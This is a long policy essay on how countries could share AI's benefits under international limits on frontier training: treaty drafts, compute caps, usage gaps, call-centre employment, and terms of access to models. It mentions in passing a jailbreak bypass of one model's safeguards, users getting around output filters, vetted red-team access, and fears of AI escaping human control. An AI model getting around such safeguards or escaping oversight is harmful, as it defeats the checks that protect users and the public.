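# Sharing the benefits of AI internationally while limiting frontier development

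## What a limit on frontier development restricts and what it leaves to share

A development limit is a binding restriction on training or researching artificial intelligence (AI) systems beyond a set level. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted several international agreements that would impose one, mostly because they fear that far more capable systems could escape human control or help people build weapons. Some drafts would let people keep using today's systems. Any government deciding whether to join will want to know how its country would benefit from the AI still allowed.

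Proposals to spread those gains are called benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines it as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. The term covers deliberate efforts, not the spread that markets produce on their own. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) includes a restriction in its definition. It defines benefit sharing as fair access under conditions of safety, and treats stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities as much a part of it as redistributing money or transferring technology.

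An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the run takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Inference uses similar chips, but a country can run a model that it could never have afforded to train. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates that the computing used for training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

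Users get access to a finished model in one of two ways. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. The provider can watch for misuse, change the price, or cut off a customer or a whole country. In January 2025, the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all excluded China, Russia, Iran, Belarus, North Korea and Syria. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run the model, and nobody can withdraw it after its release.

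Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier states are the countries whose companies develop them, currently the United States and China for the most part. Most proposals for benefit sharing focus on developing countries, meaning those the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income. China is a developing country by this definition but negotiates as a frontier state.

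### Forms of development limit

The most common limit on frontier development is a cap on training compute. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most start from a compute threshold. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and inspectors can find and count the chips that supply it because they are physical objects made by a handful of companies. The proposed thresholds run from 10^21 FLOP, in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25, in one by the campaign group PauseAI. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as its threshold for classifying models as a systemic risk, so most of the proposed agreements would begin to apply well below that level.

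A second approach ties the limit to measured capabilities. Developers or public bodies test a model, and work on it stops if the tests reveal a dangerous ability, such as skill at cyberattacks or at acquiring weapons. In principle, this restricts only what is dangerous and leaves more for everyone to use. But it depends on the tests, and Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording a test can shift its results considerably and that the British government's AI Security Institute does not think evaluations can certify a system as safe. They propose combining the two methods. A compute threshold would select the models that need an audit, and national safety institutes would decide from the audit whether development must pause.

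A moratorium stops new work above some level, either for a fixed period or until certain conditions hold. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, for instance, would prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate means of safety and control exist. The conditions and who judges them are themselves matters for negotiation.

Finally, a rule can reserve the technology for particular holders. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons of 1970 recognises a few nuclear-weapon states and forbids the weapons to all other members. In AI, some proposals would give a single international laboratory the exclusive right to build the largest models, while others would give that right to a club. Dennis and colleagues describe a proposed American-led alliance whose members would develop advanced AI safely and keep high-risk frontier models from non-members.

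For a country weighing an offer of benefits, whom the limit binds may matter more than how strict it is. A cap on everyone restricts frontier states the most in the short run, because only their companies were about to cross it. A country with no frontier developers gives up an option it was unlikely to use soon and gets the same protection from disaster as everyone else, so the cap alone gives it a fairly weak claim to compensation. A limit that binds only the countries that are behind is a much worse deal for them, because they give up the technology while the leaders keep it, and the limit gives that lead legal force. The drafters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized this problem and affirmed in its preamble that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all members. Even so, Dennis and colleagues point out that the inequality between nuclear and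 non-nuclear states has become more contentious over time.

### A draft agreement as a worked case

Most proposals are too brief to show what a member could still do under them. An exception is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full treaty text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their November 2025 draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition open to all countries. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

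Members would ban every new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only techniques from an approved list, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10^22, it would need no permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A hundred thousand of them would reach 10^24 in under three hours.

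This is a low ceiling. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3×10^24 FLOP and count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by the middle of 2025. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but they chose a conservative figure because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The draft also restricts research into better methods, since these would let developers do more with the same number of operations.

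Members could keep running existing models, including those above the ceiling, as long as nobody retrained them with more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues give current versions of ChatGPT as an example. Companies would still own their chips, but any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

Under Article IV, the coalition's technical body may also exempt safety testing, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe, and an exempt training run may exceed the ceiling. Article VIII encourages research on specific applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as the work does not advance general capabilities.

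The provisions on members' access are weaker. In the preamble, the parties declare that they are "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, but this stated aim creates no duty. The chip rules give countries a stronger reason to join, which Scher and colleagues call a positive incentive. Only members may own or operate AI chips that need supervision. Chip sales between members carry a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. This advantage is limited because, under the current draft, a country outside the coalition could still rent monitored chips inside it over the internet. Scher and colleagues note that members could also close that route and cut off outsiders' access to the models themselves.

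A developing country reading the draft closely would find several gaps:

- No article obliges a company or a state to offer its models to other members, at any price. Article XIII, on the testing of new models, confirms that members get no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it.
- Supply could shrink. The two leading powers may cap the yearly production of chips, and wherever inspectors cannot verify how chips are being used, the owner must switch them off.
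- Costs might fall more slowly, since the restricted research includes the design of more efficient AI chips.
- No article provides for sharing revenue.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would make decisions by consensus, so each country would have a veto. The council could invite other countries into its deliberations, and any member could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a Portuguese-language model at 10^23 FLOP would need approval from both the US and Chinese governments. A member that later withdrew would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, which would seriously disrupt any public services it had built on them.

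The same ceiling applies to everyone, but it affects newcomers more. Companies that trained large models before the agreement took effect would keep them, while a newcomer could not lawfully train one of the same size. Even a universal cap therefore works partly as a limit on those who are behind, which strengthens their claim to a share in what already exists. Open-weight models reduce the problem, since anyone can already download them.

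The same restriction on development can come with generous or meagre terms for everyone else. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an undated text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP but distributes authority differently. Every member has a vote in a general conference, and elected members hold ten of the fifteen seats on the executive council. The draft also provides a channel for voluntary contributions to members' capacity-building, including beneficial uses of safe AI. A mid-sized training run may go ahead if the agency has not responded within thirty days, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer.

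### What remains to share

Dennis and colleagues sort the options for sharing into three groups. Resources are the inputs to AI development, namely computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Access means use of finished systems, whether hosted or open-weight. Money means a share of company profits or tax revenue. They add that a say in governance could also count as benefit sharing. The table compares what a limit would leave available with the terms of the November 2025 draft.

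| What countries could share | Kind of sharing | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Access | Use continues, but owners need not offer them abroad |
| New models within the limit | Access | Free training below 10^22 FLOP; American and Chinese approval needed up to 10^24 |
| Specialised tools, such as medical systems | Access | Research encouraged; exemptions from the ceiling possible |
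| Chips | Resources | Sales between members normally allowed; production may face a cap |
| Revenue | Money | No provision |
| A say in decisions | Governance | The United States and China decide; others may advise |

Of these groups, a development limit shrinks resources the most. Under the draft, members may not teach, publish or fund research that falls under the ban, so they could not share the most valuable knowledge of training methods. Chips are also less useful to a country that may not use them for large training runs, though they would still be useful for inference and specialised tools. The limit leaves money and access to existing models largely intact. Money has the further advantage that the recipient can spend it on something other than AI.

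### Why share at all

A government decides which of these things to ask for or offer based on what it wants from sharing. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three motives. The first is growth. AI could raise productivity and improve health care and schooling in poorer countries, but without deliberate effort much of the gain may stay in rich ones. The second is technological self-determination, a nation's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests. The third is geopolitical. Frontier states can use benefits to win partners and markets, or to draw other countries into agreements on safety.

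A single offer can serve one motive for sharing AI and damage another. Suppose a frontier state gives a poorer country free hosted access to a model for its clinics and tax offices. This is probably the quickest way to help the country's economy grow. But the country comes to depend on a system that a foreign provider can switch off, and the frontier state may later threaten to do so unless the country changes some unrelated policy. Dennis and colleagues observe that anyone who cares about self-determination will see such leverage as a harm, while the state that holds it may see it as an advantage. The same would be true of a condition that the country build no competing model.

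Giving the country chips and training its engineers would reduce the dependence, though at greater expense. It could also add another competitor. Dennis and colleagues cite theoretical work on AI races by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower and so may tempt the follower into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Here the aim of self-determination conflicts with the geopolitical aim of reducing dangerous competition.

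A binding limit makes the conflict harder to avoid because it forbids independent development of the most capable systems. A government that mainly wants growth could accept hosted models, specialised tools and money as a reasonable exchange for signing. But a government that mainly wants independence will ask for chips, open-weight models and votes, which frontier states have the most reason to withhold.

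## Who gains from AI under a limit if nothing is shared

Without a sharing scheme, countries would still get AI from companies that sell it or give it away. How much a government can reasonably ask for in return for signing a limit depends on how far this distribution reaches and whether the limit would help or hinder it.

### Use, computing power and revenue

The most regularly published figures on AI use come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft collects anonymised usage data and adjusts it for the market shares of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. It divides countries into a Global North and a Global South, which match the World Bank's income groups only roughly. The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come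 from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's September update by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

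Microsoft describes this as a widening divide. The gap has widened in percentage points but barely changed in relative terms, because use grew by about a quarter in both groups. The measure probably understates the gap in what people get out of AI, because someone who asks a chatbot one question counts the same as a programmer who uses it all day.

Much of the gap in AI use comes from unequal internet access. About 90% of people in the North are online, against 66% in the South. Dividing AI users by people online gives roughly 31% in the North and 23% in the South, a much smaller difference. This calculation is crude because Microsoft already uses internet access in its estimate of AI use.

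Income affects AI use most in poorer countries. An earlier edition of Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that the gap in use widens sharply where GDP per head is below $20,000, and that fewer than 10% of people use AI in some of the least developed countries. Middle-income countries use AI much more than low-income ones. They generated more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam (World Bank, 2025). In low-income countries only 27% of people are online, according to International Telecommunication Union data cited in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026), so even a free hosted model could not reach most of those who are offline.

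Computing capacity is distributed more unequally than AI use. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report* (2025) finds that high-income countries dominate this capacity, and Okolo and Raji cite a count that places almost half of the world's data centres in the United States. Revenue goes to the companies that own the AI systems, so a subscription sold in Jakarta is income for a company in California. High-income countries also dominate funding for AI start-ups, which is a rough guide to where future profits will go.

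### Why capability keeps rising under a compute cap

The distribution of gains from AI would keep changing under a limit. A cap on training compute limits the number of operations in a training run, but developers also improve their data and algorithms, so the same number of operations yields a better model each year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore expects AI to keep improving even under a cap below the amount of compute that developers commonly use.

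*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, after t years a run at a cap of C operations can do what would have taken C × g^t operations with the original methods. The table applies this formula to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. The last column assumes a slower rate, for illustration only.

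| Years under the cap | Sixfold gain a year | Twofold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^24 |

At the sixfold rate, a hundredfold gain takes about two years and seven months. By then a run of 10^22 FLOP, which the draft would let anyone carry out without permission, could produce the same capability as a run at the original ceiling. To hold capability constant, the members would have to cut the ceiling each year to a sixth of the previous year's level.

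This is why the draft also restricts research. Most gains in efficiency start as experiments, and they spread when researchers publish them or change jobs. A ban on publishing, teaching and funding such work would mean fewer discoveries, and each would reach fewer developers. The cap itself would probably also slow progress somewhat. Ho and colleagues measured the sixfold rate while companies were training ever larger models, and the benefits of some techniques appear only in large runs. How far the rate would fall is unknown. Research restrictions are also harder to enforce than a cap, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect ideas.

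### Whether a limit would protect incumbents

Suppose the best model in use when the limit takes effect took 10^26 FLOP to train. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so without a limit, buyers could get a comparable model from a rival after about that long. Under the cap, a rival may not train with that much compute. It has to wait until better methods let a 10^24 FLOP run match the older model, which takes two years and seven months if efficiency improves sixfold a year and more than six and a half years if it doubles each year. Meanwhile, the owner's revenue could hold steady, and it no longer has to pay for an even larger successor, which would have been one of its biggest costs.

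The research restrictions that make a limit safer would therefore also prolong the incumbents' advantage, and competition from newcomers might be lost. Two newcomers, DeepSeek and Grok, were among the five most used AI tools of 2025, according to a World Bank working paper on web traffic, reposted in China as *到底谁在使用人工智能？* (roughly, "Who is actually using AI?"). The draft's ceiling would have barred DeepSeek from training its V3 model. Even with these new rivals, ChatGPT had 77% of the traffic to the top 60 tools in April 2025.

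A limit could also have the opposite effect and turn models into cheap commodities. The leader could not pull ahead, because its new models would have to stay under the same ceiling as everyone else's. As methods improved, more companies could match the old frontier models, and competition would push prices down towards the cost of inference. Buyers would have many options from the start, since dozens of existing models are already above the ceiling and would stay in use. If one of the best models is open-weight, anyone with enough chips can run it and undercut the owners of the others.

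Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how quickly followers learn better methods. If researchers keep publishing, the protection wears off within a few years. If the treaty requires secrecy or the companies keep their methods secret, it could last for most of a decade. The number of independent owners at the start also matters. One company with a clear lead could charge high prices until the others caught up, whereas four or five with similar models would probably compete even if nobody else could enter the market.

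A chip shortage could make both predictions wrong. The draft allows members to cap chip production, which could make computing power for inference scarce. Competition between model owners would then do little to lower prices, and the profits would go to whoever owned the chips. Developing countries own few models or chips, so they would pay the higher prices and receive almost none of the profit, unless a scheme taxed it on their behalf.

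### Labour as an export

Cheap AI could leave some countries worse off even if the world as a whole gains. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz explain why in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021). Many developing countries have grown by selling low-wage labour, either directly as services or built into manufactured goods. If a machine can do the same work for less, foreign buyers stop paying for the workers. Wages fall, and the country's exports buy fewer imports. The savings go to the buyers and to the owners of the technology, most of them in rich countries. A rich country can tax its winners to compensate its losers, but a poor country cannot tax the foreign company that displaced its workers.

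Call centres are a good early test because they sell labour across borders and chatbots can do part of the work. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, the workforce-data company Revelio Labs reports that global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year on year in each of the eight most recent quarters, the only such falls in 70 quarterly readings since 2009. The decline started in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move with other white-collar employment, but since the release of ChatGPT it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar employment has kept growing.

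That last comparison is the strongest evidence that AI had an effect, because a general slowdown would have hurt the other office jobs too. Causes specific to call centres are still possible. The workers' alternatives are mostly worse. Of those who move to other jobs, only 10.8% go into technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half go to other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

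Contact-centre employment in the Philippines is still growing. It rose from 1.62 million people in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025, and the industry's trade association projects about 1.73 million for 2026 (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*). The global industry could shrink even so, if companies cut their expensive staff first and move some of the remaining work to cheaper places. AI may help them do so. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily once software handles the language barrier. An early translation feature on eBay had a similar effect on goods, raising international exports by 17.5%.

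The industry's forecasts are less optimistic. The wider outsourcing sector employed about 1.9 million people and took in $40 billion in 2025, according to its association. In 2022 the association had set a target of 2.5 million workers and $59 billion in revenue for 2028. In July 2026 it cut these to between 1.85 and 2.14 million workers and between $43.3 and $50.5 billion. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, points out that the lower employment figure would be a fall from 2025. He quotes the association's head, Jack Madrid, who presents the change as a shift "from capacity to capability", with fewer new jobs but more value from each worker. Both new scenarios imply that revenue per worker will rise, from about $21,000 in 2025 to about $23,500 in 2028. But the 2022 plan implied almost the same figure for 2028, so the association now expects fewer jobs than it did then, with about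 the same revenue per worker.

AI may be only part of the reason for the cut. The association also blamed global competition, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026). In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan also cites proposed American laws against offshoring. He calculates that reaching the upper target would take growth of about 4% a year, close to the 3.7% of 2025, so the cut looks to him partly like a correction to an overambitious plan. The employment totals may also make the industry look healthier than it is. Ammachchi explains that Philippine employers can suspend workers for up to six months without dismissing them, and that former employees accuse one American company of doing this to at least 1,500 people.

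So far, the evidence supports a mild version of Korinek and Stiglitz's argument. AI appears to be narrowing a route into office work that many developing countries relied on, but in the largest industry providing such work, AI has only slowed growth, not yet reversed it. A limit on frontier development would offer modest protection against this, because the models that now answer customers' calls would stay in use and probably get cheaper. It would better protect workers whose jobs existing models cannot do.

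### The case that sharing is redundant

Dennis and colleagues describe one objection to benefit sharing, which is that markets may spread AI well enough by themselves. The two reasons they give are that software spreads more easily than physical technology and that companies want to serve developing countries, where populations and incomes are growing. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's Llama 3.1 were already available in most countries when the paper was written.

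The figures on use support this objection. The share of people in the Global South who use AI rose from 13.1% to 16.2% in about a year, at nearly the same relative pace as in the North, without any international scheme. Companies have also improved their models in languages other than English. Microsoft reports that accuracy in Japanese on a standard knowledge test rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80% with GPT-4o, and that the gap with English shrank from 20 percentage points to 9. Japan is a rich market, but AI use in Laos also grew by 31% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, from a low base.

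The objection applies to general-purpose software for people who have a device, a connection and a widely spoken language. These people make up a large and growing share of the population in middle-income countries. A scheme that gave Indonesian office workers a free chatbot would mostly pay for something they already have.

It applies much less well to low-income countries, where most people are offline. The market also serves small languages less well. Microsoft finds lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos even after adjusting for income and internet access. Companies also have little reason to build tools for people who cannot pay, such as a diagnostic system for a disease found mainly in poor rural districts. Selling a product abroad does not share its profits, the chips it runs on or a say in its rules.

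A limit could weaken the objection even where it now holds. Companies spread their products partly because they compete for users, and they can cut prices because chips and methods keep improving. Restrictions on chip production and research would slow those improvements. If the limit also protected incumbents from competition, they would have less reason to seek poorer customers. The objection is therefore much stronger under a loose cap that leaves research free than under a strict agreement, which is the kind that most needs other countries' consent.

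### What poor countries would forgo

Under most proposals, as Finke notes, the limit would eventually end, so the gains it holds back would mainly arrive late. This is clearest in medicine. The draft exempts specialised medical tools, so the delay would affect advances that need more capable general models, for instance to run a whole research programme.

Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, nearly all of them in Africa. Suppose unrestricted AI would soon have produced a treatment that halved these deaths, and a limit delays it by three years. Roughly 900,000 more people would die. Africa has about 1.5 billion people, so counting only lives, Africans would still gain from the limit if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.06 percentage points. No one can say with confidence how many such advances there would be, but if the limit delayed ten of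 them, the break-even point would be 0.6 percentage points.

Researchers who consider extinction a serious possibility put the risk far above either figure, so for them the limit is justified. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero will count only the deaths from malaria. The calculation also assumes that the limit removes the risk. If it only postpones the danger, and nobody makes AI safer in the meantime, more people die of malaria during the delay and few are saved from extinction. This is a practical concern because the efficiency gains that would eventually make the treatment possible under the cap would also make dangerous systems possible.

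Slower growth could be a larger loss than delayed medicine. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and Dennis and colleagues cite a projection that 590 million still will in 2030 at the present rate of progress. If more capable AI would have added one percentage point to a poor country's yearly growth, a five-year delay would leave its income about 5% lower than it would have been. Some economists expect AI to have only a modest effect, in which case a limit would slow growth only slightly. Others think the effect could be very large because AI may replace human labour cheaply across the economy. But such AI would do the most damage to countries that export labour, so without sharing they might see little of the growth it produced.

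A country where 8% of adults use AI would probably lose less from a limit than one where half do, unless its users each benefit far more because doctors and teachers are scarce there. Middle-income countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia have more to lose because many of their people already use AI and their companies are building products on foreign models, which would improve more slowly under a limit.

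## Sharing access to AI systems

Existing models are the easiest thing to share under a development limit because companies have already trained them and a new user needs little more than a device and an internet connection. But "access" ranges from a free chatbot that the provider can withdraw at any time to a permanent copy of the model.

The American company Anthropic already sells the same technology on two sets of terms. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model at the same price. Anthropic released both on 9 November 2026. Anyone in a supported country can buy Fable, which has safeguards that restrict its use in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos lacks those safeguards, and only approved security and life-science organisations may use it.

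### The parts of an access scheme

Access schemes usually start with a list of eligible countries. The members of an agreement could exclude states that refuse to join, as the leading American companies have excluded China and Russia. A scheme may then limit access to particular organisations, such as public hospitals, or to people who can prove their identity.

The sponsor also has to choose a model and decide who pays for it. Few people in the poorest countries could afford the normal price. Dennis and colleagues calculate that in January 2025, a year of ChatGPT at $20 a month came to at least 20% of average yearly income in a low-income country. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix and Microsoft do, but no leading AI developer had tried sliding-scale prices by then. Dennis and colleagues doubt that large cuts are likely, because some developers were already losing money and customers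 in rich countries could get the low price by hiding their location with a virtual private network.

Governments could subsidise poorer countries' access to AI systems. Donors already subsidise vaccines for these countries through Gavi, and the US Export-Import Bank finances foreign purchases of American technology. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the bank authorised nearly $8 million for AI purchases by low- and middle-income countries, which is very little for so many countries. A frontier state has a commercial reason to pay more, since a subsidy brings users to its own companies. But a recipient would do better with money it can spend on any supplier's models.

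Access also comes with rules on use. When Fable's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, normally answers it instead, and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* also states that the company keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Here the provider writes the rules and monitors compliance. An international scheme could give either job to another body, though only the provider sees the traffic.

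A scheme for sharing access needs rules for ending that access and for challenging the decision. A provider can cut a user off, and its government can order it to do so. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on general sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company believed the order was about a bypass of Fable's safeguards that it considered minor.

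Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). Its less powerful models stayed available (Fortune, 2026). Two weeks later, the Commerce Secretary allowed trusted cybersecurity teams to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed blocked (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

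A foreign clinic that relied on Fable would have lost access for nearly three weeks because of a dispute it had no part in. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models but objected that this order did not follow a fair and transparent process. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks would make it easier to cut off foreign users while domestic users kept access, which would give a government less reason to hesitate.

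In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues call current access to AI "fragile and reversible" and want the G7 countries to guarantee it through binding access rights and continuity clauses. A useful guarantee for a clinic would include written reasons for any cutoff, a notice period, a reviewer independent of both the provider and its government, and continued service during an appeal except in an emergency. These terms would not physically stop a government from cutting the service, but they would give the clinic time to switch providers and grounds for compensation. Smaller disputes already have a partial remedy, since a security team or life scientist whose legitimate questions keep triggering Fable's safeguards can apply to Anthropic for adjusted ones.

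### Controls and their side effects

Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) lists settings that a frontier state could adjust to share AI without losing its lead or spreading dangerous capabilities. Each setting affects how useful the model is, how easily people can misuse it, and how much the recipient depends on the provider.

The shared model can be general or specialised. Justen suggests sharing tools for particular fields, such as health care or supply chains, because general models are harder to evaluate. A model that only reads chest X-rays cannot write malware, but it also cannot draft a letter or translate a leaflet, so a country would need many such tools and somebody willing to build each one. Specialised models are often small enough to run on local computers, which reduces dependence. Bioni and colleagues favour light, open models for health, justice and education,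 partly to save computing power. But a narrow purpose does not guarantee safety, since a model that designs proteins could be more dangerous than a general chatbot.

The provider could also offer an older model, and Justen suggests one to three generations behind its best. The loss is small for routine work, and Anthropic recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.2 for most everyday tasks. But the loss can be large on hard work. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on paid freelance projects, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%. Older models are usually less dangerous because they can do less and testers have had longer to find their flaws. Access to them may also be more secure, since the June order did not affect them.

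A country with access to AI models one generation behind the best normally gets a better model whenever the provider releases a new one. If a development limit slows or stops new generations, the country stays behind for as long as the limit lasts, unless the agreement sets a date for opening the best existing model to everyone.

Filters on outputs impose a small burden on average, but most of it falls on a few users. Quartz (2026) reported that in early data Fable 5 handled more than 95% of sessions without passing a question to the weaker model. Office workers and teachers would rarely notice the filters, but a laboratory that studies infectious diseases might run into them every day, and such laboratories are among the users that poor countries most need to support. Filters reduce misuse but do not prevent it, because users keep finding ways around them. They also make countries more dependent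 on a foreign company, which decides which of their research questions its best model will answer.

Monitoring can range from real-time checks to occasional audits. It has little effect on performance for the user and helps the provider catch people who get past the filters, but it reduces privacy. A health ministry that sends patients' records through a foreign model gives the provider a detailed view of its work, and a tax office or police force would reveal even more. Anthropic is preparing a partial remedy, in which automated monitoring runs on prompts and answers that stay in the customer's own systems. A government could then accept safety checks without handing over its records.

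AI providers can remove a model's usual filters for users who accept closer monitoring. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme for security specialists as such an exchange. A country with an infectious-disease institute could ask for the same terms in biology. The institute would get more useful answers, and the provider would see more of its research.

The power to revoke access does more than any other control to limit the damage once misuse is discovered. The provider can close one account, or disable a model for everyone if testers find a serious flaw. But a sensible government will not build essential services on a system it may lose, so revocable access is less valuable even if nobody ever revokes it. A hospital that uses the model, for example, has to keep its paper forms and train staff to work without it. A narrower power would reduce this problem.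 For instance, the contract could let the provider close individual accounts at once but require notice before it cuts off a whole country.

Speed limits restrict how fast a model runs or how many copies a customer can run at once. A modest limit would hardly affect a nurse who asks one question per patient, but it would constrain a research institute, because the newest models do their hardest work in groups. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subordinate copies on one task. Limits on parallel use therefore hinder large cyberattacks and attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers in bulk, while leaving simple uses unaffected. They would also let a recipient look things up but not run a large research programme, which may be why a frontier state would impose them.

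### Four ways to provide access

Actual schemes combine these settings. The table compares four common combinations.

| Arrangement | Usefulness | Misuse risk | Dependence | Who can end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised hosted access | High for ordinary work, limited in security and biology | Low | High | The provider, its government or the funder |
| Vetted access | Highest, for the few who qualify | Low to moderate, with fewer filters but closer monitoring | High | The provider or its government |
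| Locally hosted copy under licence | High, and data can stay in the country | Moderate, depending on who runs the computers | Moderate, mainly for updates | Whoever controls the computers |
| Open-weight release | High where skills and computers exist | Highest | Lowest | Nobody |

Subsidised hosted access is the quickest option to start. The recipient needs no advanced chips, and the provider maintains the model and can correct its faults for every user at once. The subsidy adds another way to lose access, because a new government in the donor country can stop paying even if the provider wants to continue. Hosted access of this kind suits uses that could be interrupted without great harm, such as lesson planning or translation.

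Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because the skills needed to find and fix a software flaw also help an attacker exploit it, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Vetted access lets defenders who pass the company's checks work with fewer restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI runs a similar system for its own cyber-capable models.

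Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes the three tiers that Anthropic's programme has had since October 2026. Security teams, infrastructure operators and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the Defense tier. The Red Team tier also allows authorised attacks on a client's own systems and admits only organisations. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and covers tests of power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of this tier, so a Kenyan electricity company that wanted to use it to test its own grid would need a foreign government's approval.

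The entry conditions may also exclude small teams. According to a summary on a Korean software forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), members must let Anthropic retain their data, and those in the Defense tier must adopt phishing-resistant logins by 15 December. Before October, according to the same summary, only some vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. New security teams in poor countries often have no record of reported flaws and no staff to handle the paperwork. A sharing scheme could pay for help with both.

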